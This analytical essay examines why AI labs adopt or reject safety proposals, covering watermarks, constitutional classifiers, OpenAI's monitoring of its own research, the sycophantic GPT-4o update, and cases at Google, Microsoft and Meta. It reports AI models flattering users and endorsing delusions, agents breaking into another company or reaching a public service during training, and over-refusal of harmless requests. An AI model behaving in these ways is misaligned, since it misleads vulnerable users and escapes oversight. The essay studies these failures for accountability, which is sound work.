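Labs don't always demand proof that a harm has already happened. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's test results can be enough to require safeguards against biological weapons before any attack. The argument for acting early is stronger for these weapons because one attack could kill thousands. But where a lab does demand that proof, an analyst has to provide evidence that her colleagues on the biology team don't need.

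### Two decisions about marking AI-written text

OpenAI and Google each developed a way to watermark text written by their chatbots, but they made different decisions about using it. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from several plausible ones. The watermark uses a secret key to tilt those choices slightly. Readers don't notice the difference, but software with the key can find the pattern in a long enough passage, so a teacher could check whether a chatbot wrote an essay.

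Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had debated its watermark internally for about two years, and that the watermark had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's own testing found no loss of quality in the marked text.

In a worldwide poll that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users that month was less encouraging. It found that 69% believed cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the user survey's results.

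In a 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, OpenAI said it had given marking images, video and sound priority over its text watermark. People widely consider those media riskier. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI* quotes the company's other reasons. The watermark survived paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by running the text through a translator or another model. OpenAI also worried that it would stigmatise people who write in English as a second language and use AI to help them.

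*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google put into its Gemini chatbot. Google sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version of the model and compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with and without the watermark, across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by about 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by about 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the SynthID-Text mark, which is much the same weakness that OpenAI's tool has, so that weakness alone cannot explain why Google launched its watermark and OpenAI didn't.

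Google and OpenAI measured different effects of watermarking. Google tested whether people rate watermarked answers lower, which they have little reason to do because they can't see the watermark. Its trial could not show how many students would leave once they learned that a teacher could check their essays. OpenAI's survey came much closer to measuring that, but it asked people to predict their own behaviour, and people who threaten to leave a product often stay. Announcing a watermark in a few countries and seeing who left would have been a better experiment, but OpenAI would have risked more than Google because its chatbot had more users to lose.

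Willison argues that a watermark would make sense only if ChatGPT had no competitors. Anyone determined to cheat could use an unmarked model, so he thinks the watermark would be both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. He is plausibly right about the competitive disadvantage, given the 30% figure, but the watermark would be ineffective only against determined cheats. A student who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not bother to translate it into French and back to remove the watermark. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* accepts that watermarking depends on cooperation between developers and is of limited use when the stakes are high, but sets the more modest goal of making evasion hard enough that people can identify most AI-generated content.

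The strongest objection to a detector is the risk of false accusations. If it wrongly flags 1 honest essay in 1,000, a school system that checks a million honest essays would falsely accuse 1,000 students, and some teachers would treat the software's answer as final. So OpenAI had respectable grounds for refusing. But the poll about rivals gave it a commercial reason to find those grounds convincing, and outsiders can't tell whether the risk to students or the commercial interest counted for more.

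### Making the safeguard cheaper

Many safeguards work by refusing requests, including some harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 model refused more than a third of them outright. A lab that sees a result like that has good reason to reject another proposed filter.

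Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers shows how much a cheaper design can help. These separate models check what users ask Claude and what it answers, to stop people getting help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single tricks that get a model to answer a range of forbidden questions.

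*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours, by the paper's estimate, attacking an early prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to most of the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for a real product. The researchers then built a practical version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind.

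Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced refusals and extra computing again in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A lightweight check screens every exchange, partly by reading the model's internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more computing. The first check can flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm there uses some computing but doesn't turn a user away. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%.

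If a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are real attempts to build a weapon, a filter that wrongly refuses 0.38% of harmless requests turns away 38,000 of them a day, or 380 for every dangerous request. At 0.05%, it turns away 5,000, or 50 for every dangerous request. That would still annoy many people, but a product manager would find the lower rate much easier to accept, and the safety team wouldn't have to win an argument about how likely an attack is.

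OpenAI's new monitoring of its own research has a similar design, in which the classifiers pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the overhead is roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, and it varies a good deal between types of work. Constantin overstates this by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If a tenth of the company's computing were under monitoring, the overhead would come to about 2% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the real share. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

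This proposal also didn't have to pass the hardest test, an A/B test, because the monitoring applies to research and users never see it. It does burden researchers, who have to put up with false alarms. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

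Delay may have been the larger burden. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The company admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

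OpenAI could hardly argue that the harm was hypothetical, since its models had already broken into another company. The analyst has no such incident to point to, so she needs the reminder to reduce use very little. She could show it only at a natural pause after several hours, and at most once a day. Each of these limits would make the drop in use smaller, but might also reduce the benefit.

### Legal exposure

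A safety proposal can be accepted without any test if the law requires the change. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

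The analyst may therefore already have won the argument about some teenagers, though her lab's lawyers could dispute whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion. For adults she has to rely on vaguer risks, such as a lawsuit from a bereaved family. A company lawyer might support her because of that risk, since a break reminder is cheap and would be evidence that the company took care.

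Legal risk can also discourage employees from making a strong case for a safety proposal. A memo estimating 3,000 crises a year is strong evidence for adding the reminder, but if the lab refuses, anyone who sues can use the memo as strong evidence against the lab. An employee who has had legal training may leave the number out or raise the matter only in conversation. This reduces the lab's legal risk but makes the proposal much easier to reject.

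### Speaking the product team's language

Researchers have found in interviews that responsible-AI staff know how their colleagues will judge them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners in industry. The practitioners described employers that measured success with short-term product figures, which poorly suited work whose benefits are slow or hard to measure. Bad press was among the most common reasons for a company to change anything.

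In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues report similar problems among technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to quantify ethics when the company based rewards on metrics. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. As a result, workers took a personal risk when they raised concerns, especially if they were from marginalised groups.

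People proposing safety work sometimes present it in terms the product team already uses. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Where fairness work had little money or support, practitioners attached it to existing company requirements, such as privacy assessments, or expressed it in the kind of quantitative metrics that developers already used. They worried that these tactics might compromise the work.

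Justifying a safety proposal by its commercial benefits can backfire. Suppose an analyst argues that a reminder to take breaks will pay for itself because users who take breaks stay with the product longer. She may get her A/B test more quickly, but if it shows a 1% fall in returning users, the proposal fails by her own standard, and she will find it hard to argue afterwards that retention was never the point. It is a little safer to argue that the reminder will reduce complaints or bad publicity, because those are at least related to the harm it is meant to prevent.

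None of these studies measured whether framing a proposal this way makes a company more likely to accept it. They record what staff do and what they think of it, mostly at companies that weren't building frontier models. They do suggest why some proposals are cut down to what the company can measure before they reach the head of product.

### What rivals would do

The argument executives make most openly is about competition, and it is stronger than it first sounds. If a lab adds an unpopular safeguard and its rivals do not, some users may leave for a chatbot with weaker protections. The harm then continues elsewhere, and the careful lab has less money for safety research and less influence over other labs' practices. A lab that cares about total harm, not just its own share, could therefore justify refusing a good safeguard. OpenAI's framework already makes a version of this allowance for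 severe risks.

The argument's strength depends on the safeguard. It is strong for the watermark, since users would notice it, some would dislike it, and switching is easy, but weak for a break reminder that users can dismiss with one click. Monitoring inside the company slows a lab down, but the lab loses ground only if its rivals keep going. Whether they would was an open question in August 2026. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down as long as its own safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought that the length and robustness of OpenAI's effort would depend partly on market pressure.

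The argument's main weakness is that every lab can make it about every other lab. Two companies might each be willing to add a safeguard if the other did, yet both refuse because neither wants to go first. The obvious remedy is for them to agree that both will add it.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability thresholds and limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman cite OpenAI's decision in September to suspend training and evaluation of its most capable models, which they say hurt the company competitively. OpenAI made that decision without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards.

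The pause is an imperfect example because the company might have had to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Still, the company lost time, and a competitor with no incidents to fix could have used that time to catch up.

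Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* collects objections to OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should go, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. To measure capability, they suggest using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word, together with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. These gaps are serious because an agreement that nobody can check won't reassure a lab that is afraid of going first.

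Hours earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a plan that relies on law. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and to have the power to block their training or release. He also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A law would bind labs that refuse to sign an agreement, which are the ones that worry everyone else, but it would take longer to adopt and amend than an agreement. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and InfoCom reports that no safety incident prompted the decision.

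Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also disputes that a careful lab must lose. He accepts that commercial pressure can lower standards but believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

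He is describing his own company, and the essay gives no figure for the lost revenue. But the recruiting story suggests a test that a proposal could pass. A safeguard that engineers, parents or business customers admire may attract some people as well as drive others away, and the A/B test will miss most of the people it attracts because they aren't users yet. Watermarks fit this test poorly because the people who like them are often teachers, while many paying users are students. A break reminder might do better with parents.

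Neither man's plan would help the analyst much, because both concern how capable models become and how fast. The closest thing she has to a shared standard is California's rule, which also applies to her lab's competitors, but only for users they know to be minors.

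## Which proposals and warnings have been turned down, and why?

Most arguments like the analyst's take place in meetings and never become public. A few have, and the best documented is about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI published an account of the mistake within a week. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed that year at the company in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

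### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI improves the models in ChatGPT by trying many small changes to training separately and combining those that help into one candidate. The April candidate changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

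Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. One change raises that weight to 30%, and the honest answer still scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if tested alone. With both changes, the ratings carry 40% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

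The candidate generally did well in the automated tests, and the safety tests that could have blocked its release did not cover flattery. Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". In the A/B test, the company looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well when the company tested whether users liked it. The test could confirm that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether pleasing users was the right goal.

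Only the hands-on tests, or "vibe checks", raised any concerns. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns.

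There was a case for launching, since people who test every update probably dislike something about most of them, and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would ship very little. To judge how much weight the testers deserved, it would help to know how often they had been right when the company launched despite their unease, but OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

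Users objected almost immediately. The chatbot told one person, who was joking, that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects worse reports. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated the user on speaking the truth so clearly. Late that Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage while it prepared the full rollback.

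OpenAI promised that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch and could block a launch over it. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, since it had not announced this one. Georgetown Law found that by the end of July OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked in its brief who had authorised the release, which OpenAI's account does not say.

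### What reporters and plaintiffs added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the candidate HH and that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

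Three of the employees said that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy in HH. If so, the testers had named a specific fault, and it was one that OpenAI had recently told its models to avoid. OpenAI's account could still be true, because people may discuss a worry at length without entering it in a formal test report. But OpenAI's defence relies on the warning having been vague, and the employees' account weakens that defence.

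The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, and Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG drew no comparable outcry, and a milder form of the problem the company had just apologised for was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

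OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. The company tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but brought it back for paying customers after they protested. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Concern about usage could therefore count against a safety change even after it had passed every review.

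The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases that reporters gather cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. Few of these can have had much to do with HH, because it was the default for only a few days.

The lawsuits mostly concern GPT-4o as a whole, not the April update. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese register of AI incidents that cites the Associated Press, summarises seven suits from November 2025. The plaintiffs represent six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide, and allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. The register also lists an October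 2026 suit in which eight US states accuse the company of harming children and deceiving parents.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a California judge consolidated 13 suits against OpenAI in February 2026. Consolidation is procedural and does not decide whether the claims are true. OpenAI has made the narrower admissions that launching HH was the wrong call and that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

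### Microsoft and the names of living artists

In 2022 Microsoft was preparing Bing Image Creator, which generates images from written descriptions using an OpenAI model. Members of Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, found that prompts naming an artist and a medium, such as painting, produced images they could hardly tell from the artist's own work. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes their memo. They proposed blocking living artists' names in prompts and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

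Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither of the memo's recommendations before it launched the tool in its test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts may be accurate, because Microsoft could have addressed those concerns in other ways.

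Platformer does not identify who turned the two ideas down or why, so the reason has to be inferred from the circumstances. In a recorded meeting after an October reorganisation, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained to the team why Microsoft had cut it from roughly 30 people at its peak in 2020 to about seven. He said that pressure from the chief technology officer and the chief executive to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said that the work was moving into the product teams. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023.

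Microsoft had good reason to reject the marketplace, but not the block on artists' names. The marketplace would have been a new business that needed agreements with thousands of artists, and it made no sense to delay an image tool for it. Blocking names would have taken little work. Users could have got round the block by describing a style without naming the artist, but most people who want a picture in someone's style start with the name. The team also presented the harm as damage to Microsoft's brand, using terms the business already used, as practitioners elsewhere describe doing. By the employees' account, Microsoft still adopted neither measure.

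### Google's review of Bard

Google's case involves a formal review and a dispute over who set it aside. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. When Google asked staff to try the chatbot, one wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another begged the company not to launch, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues opened.

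Members of the group that upheld Google's AI principles concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled them. Gennai said the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

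The warning failed at a different point in each account. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the head of the reviewers stopped their objection herself. If Gennai is right, it reached the people who could act on it, and they overrode it, apparently after being told of more risks than the reviewers had listed. Either way, the reviewers could only advise. Two employees said that most products did not need an ethics review, except those in sensitive areas such as biometrics and features for children.

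Competition is the reason throughout the account. In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Gennai then told her group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products for readiness in several categories, and she said child safety still had to reach 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, meaning the reduction of bias.

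Openly lowering one standard while keeping another at least lets people examine the decision afterwards, which is better than launching in the hope that nobody looks at the scores. Some employees thought that Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg does not report that Bard's advice on flying harmed anyone. The reviewers were right that the chatbot would state falsehoods, but the leaders may still have been right that people could cope with that in a product Google called an experiment. Google responded to the story by saying that responsible AI remained a top priority.

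### Meta's beauty filters and AI companions

Court records document two of Meta's refusals and contain more detail about the chief executive's reasons than any leak from the other companies.

Instagram let people use filters that reshaped their faces, including some that imitated cosmetic surgery. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* describes a study Meta commissioned from the University of Chicago, which suggested that the filters harmed teenage girls' mental health. Fortune (2026) reports that 18 experts Meta had consulted gave similar advice. Meta temporarily banned filters with effects that make-up could not reproduce. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then decided that a lasting ban would be "paternalistic".

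He explained the compromise to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. Users could make and use such filters, but Meta would not make its own, and he said the company had decided "not to recommend them to people" (WYSU, 2026). The plaintiff, a young woman called KGM in court papers, says the filters contributed to her body dysmorphia, a distorted view of one's own appearance.

The experts got part of what they wanted, since a filter that Instagram doesn't recommend will reach fewer people. Zuckerberg's free-expression argument has some force for adults, who may wear what make-up they like and pay for surgery, but much less for thirteen-year-old girls. The compromise, as he described it, treated both groups alike.

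The second dispute concerns companion chatbots. In January 2026 a New Mexico court made public internal Meta documents that the state's attorney general had filed in a suit against the company. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes some of the objections. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, who led child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted Meta to block them.

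Staff also wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, a copy of the Reuters story, quotes an employee who wrote in March 2024 that they had "pushed hard" for this, but that generative AI managers had refused, "stating Mark's decision". According to notes from a meeting that February, Zuckerberg thought Meta should frame the matter around choice and "non-censorship".

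Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that New Mexico had cherry-picked the documents. He said they also show Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots, and that adults should not be able to create under-age chatbots for romance. If Stone is right, Zuckerberg accepted Davis's proposal and refused only the parental controls. The evidence for that refusal is one employee's message about what managers said Zuckerberg had decided. The message is probably accurate, since the employee had no obvious reason to invent it, but it is third-hand and doesn't give Zuckerberg's reason.

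In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and unfairly exploited children's inexperience, and imposed a $375 million penalty (Associated Press, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). In August a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). His decree, which lasts five years, also requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with children in the state, and to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram each month.

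Those findings concern Meta's conduct towards children across its platforms. As these outlets report them, neither the verdict nor the nuisance ruling establishes who turned down parental controls, or why. Meta has said it will appeal. WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the two penalties together come to less than 2% of that. The decree may change more than the penalties do, because it imposes a restriction close to the one Meta's safety staff had wanted two years earlier.

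### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI took an early warning about intimate chatbots seriously. In 2020, the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and many users had fallen in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Colleagues argued in memos and on Slack about whether adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

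In October 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax the restriction and let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He had not told his staff beforehand, and the company had introduced its advisory council on well-being only hours earlier. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI, so they had no power to block the company's decisions.

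The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that the wellbeing council unanimously opposed the planned erotic mode when OpenAI briefed it in January 2026. Members argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get round the age checks. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them that it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

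The advisers' second worry was that minors would gain access. OpenAI's system for estimating age had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would let in about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-age users each week. Staff had other concerns, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy, also opposed the plan, and OpenAI later fired her. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the company says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition.

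Altman argued publicly that OpenAI is not the world's "elected moral police". The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also suggested erotic content would help growth and revenue. OpenAI limited the plan to text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company's spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography.

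Early in March, OpenAI postponed the launch of an adult mode for ChatGPT to concentrate on other products, and by the end of the month it had delayed the launch indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff and investors. The investors thought the risks were large for such a small commercial gain. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. In September the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

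The advisers lost in January but had much of what they wanted by the end of March. Nobody outside the company can tell how much their unanimity contributed. Unlike the reviewers at Google, they were helped by the default outcome. ChatGPT already refused to write erotica, and engineers had to overcome a good deal of earlier safety training to change that, so the restriction stayed in place while the company was undecided. The investors' doubts would have mattered less if the feature had already been live and earning money.

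### The reasons, and who gives them

| Reason | Where it appears | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | GPT-4o update; adult mode | OpenAI employees; the Wall Street Journal's account of Altman's remarks |
| Weak evidence | GPT-4o update | OpenAI, in its own account |
| Users' freedom | Beauty filters; AI companions; adult mode | Zuckerberg in court; notes of a Meta meeting; Altman on X |
| Competition | Bard; OpenAI's "Code Orange" | Employees and internal messages |
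| Deadlines | Bing Image Creator, by inference | A recording of a Microsoft vice president |
| Another team's remit | Microsoft's closure of its ethics team; emotional reliance at OpenAI | Montgomery; OpenAI |

When companies reject safety proposals, they publicly cite user freedom and weak evidence. Reasons such as growth, competition and deadlines mostly come to light through employees, recordings and internal messages. This doesn't prove that the public reasons are pretexts, because a manager can sincerely believe that adults should choose for themselves and also notice that the choice is good for business. When both reasons favor the same decision, as they did for adult mode, it is impossible to tell from the decision which one mattered.

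In February 2026 OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o against the wishes of adults who felt attached to it. One man credited it with talking him out of suicide and called its removal "evil". *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day. OpenAI had given in to protests from a larger group of paying customers in August 2025, but it was willing to overrule users once few remained and lawsuits were mounting.

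Of the reasons for turning down safety proposals, growth should worry safety staff most, because the increased use that counts as success may overlap with the harm. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. But on this evidence, a team that approves updates because people return more often will count some of its unhappiest users as successes.

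Weak evidence is the hardest reason for rejecting a proposal or warning to judge from outside. It was a reasonable objection to the HH testers' concerns, just as the risk of false accusations was a reasonable objection to OpenAI's text watermark. But a company can end up with weak evidence by not looking for stronger evidence. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so the testers had only their impressions to set against good test results.

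Telling someone that a proposal belongs to another team rarely sounds like a refusal. During the months when the worst conversations were taking place, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and material that exploited children, but not yet for signs of distress. A colleague who raised such a case would have been told that it was someone else's job, when possibly nobody had that job. The closure of Microsoft's team could have had the same effect. Montgomery said that responsibility was moving into the product teams, which were under pressure to ship.

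### Why nobody can compute a rejection rate

Each of these cases became public because the company had come into conflict with someone. Users revolted against HH. The memo on Image Creator surfaced after Microsoft had dismissed the team that wrote it, and Bloomberg's sources on Bard included people who had left Google in frustration. Meta's messages came out because a state sued. Refusals that caused no such conflict had no comparable way of reaching the press.

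If wrong refusals become public more often than sound ones, the public record can greatly overstate how often a lab is wrong to refuse. Suppose a lab refuses 100 safety proposals in a year, 90 rightly and 10 wrongly. Suppose also that a wrong refusal has a 30% chance of becoming public, through an accident, a leak or a trial, and a sound one has a 1% chance. Outsiders would hear, on average, of three wrong refusals and about one sound one. They might conclude that three-quarters of the lab's refusals were mistakes, when the true share is a tenth.

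Lab B also receives 200 proposals. It refuses only 13, all of them wrongly, and at the same odds about four of these refusals become public. Each lab then has about four embarrassing stories, and an outsider couldn't tell the labs apart by reading them, however carefully. Yet lab A refuses half of what its staff propose, while lab B refuses 6.5%. Lab A is much more cautious about accepting changes, but its judgement when it refuses is far better.

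Accepted proposals are hidden too, sometimes by the company's own choice. OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was declining use. But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. If so, OpenAI accepted a safety argument and gave the public a different reason. A company facing 13 lawsuits over a model has good reason not to announce that it is withdrawing it as dangerous. Labs have the opposite incentive when they hold back a release for safety reasons, since they get credit for announcing it.

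Litigation also distorts the record because plaintiffs choose which messages to show a judge. Stone's complaint about cherry-picking could be fair even if every quoted message is genuine. Some employees may also keep their warnings out of writing for fear of a lawsuit, so the companies whose staff write frankly end up with the most damaging records.

Slow harms are probably missing from the public record more often than sudden ones. HH became a scandal because its responses were absurd and users could post them within hours. GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI published no comparable post-mortem about the decision to restore it. That decision is known mainly because reporters interviewed dozens of employees for another reason.

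A lab's absence from this list also means little. Anthropic and xAI may be missing because they made good decisions, because their staff are loyal, or because no lawsuit has yet opened their files. Meta has the fullest record partly because so many states and school districts have sued it.

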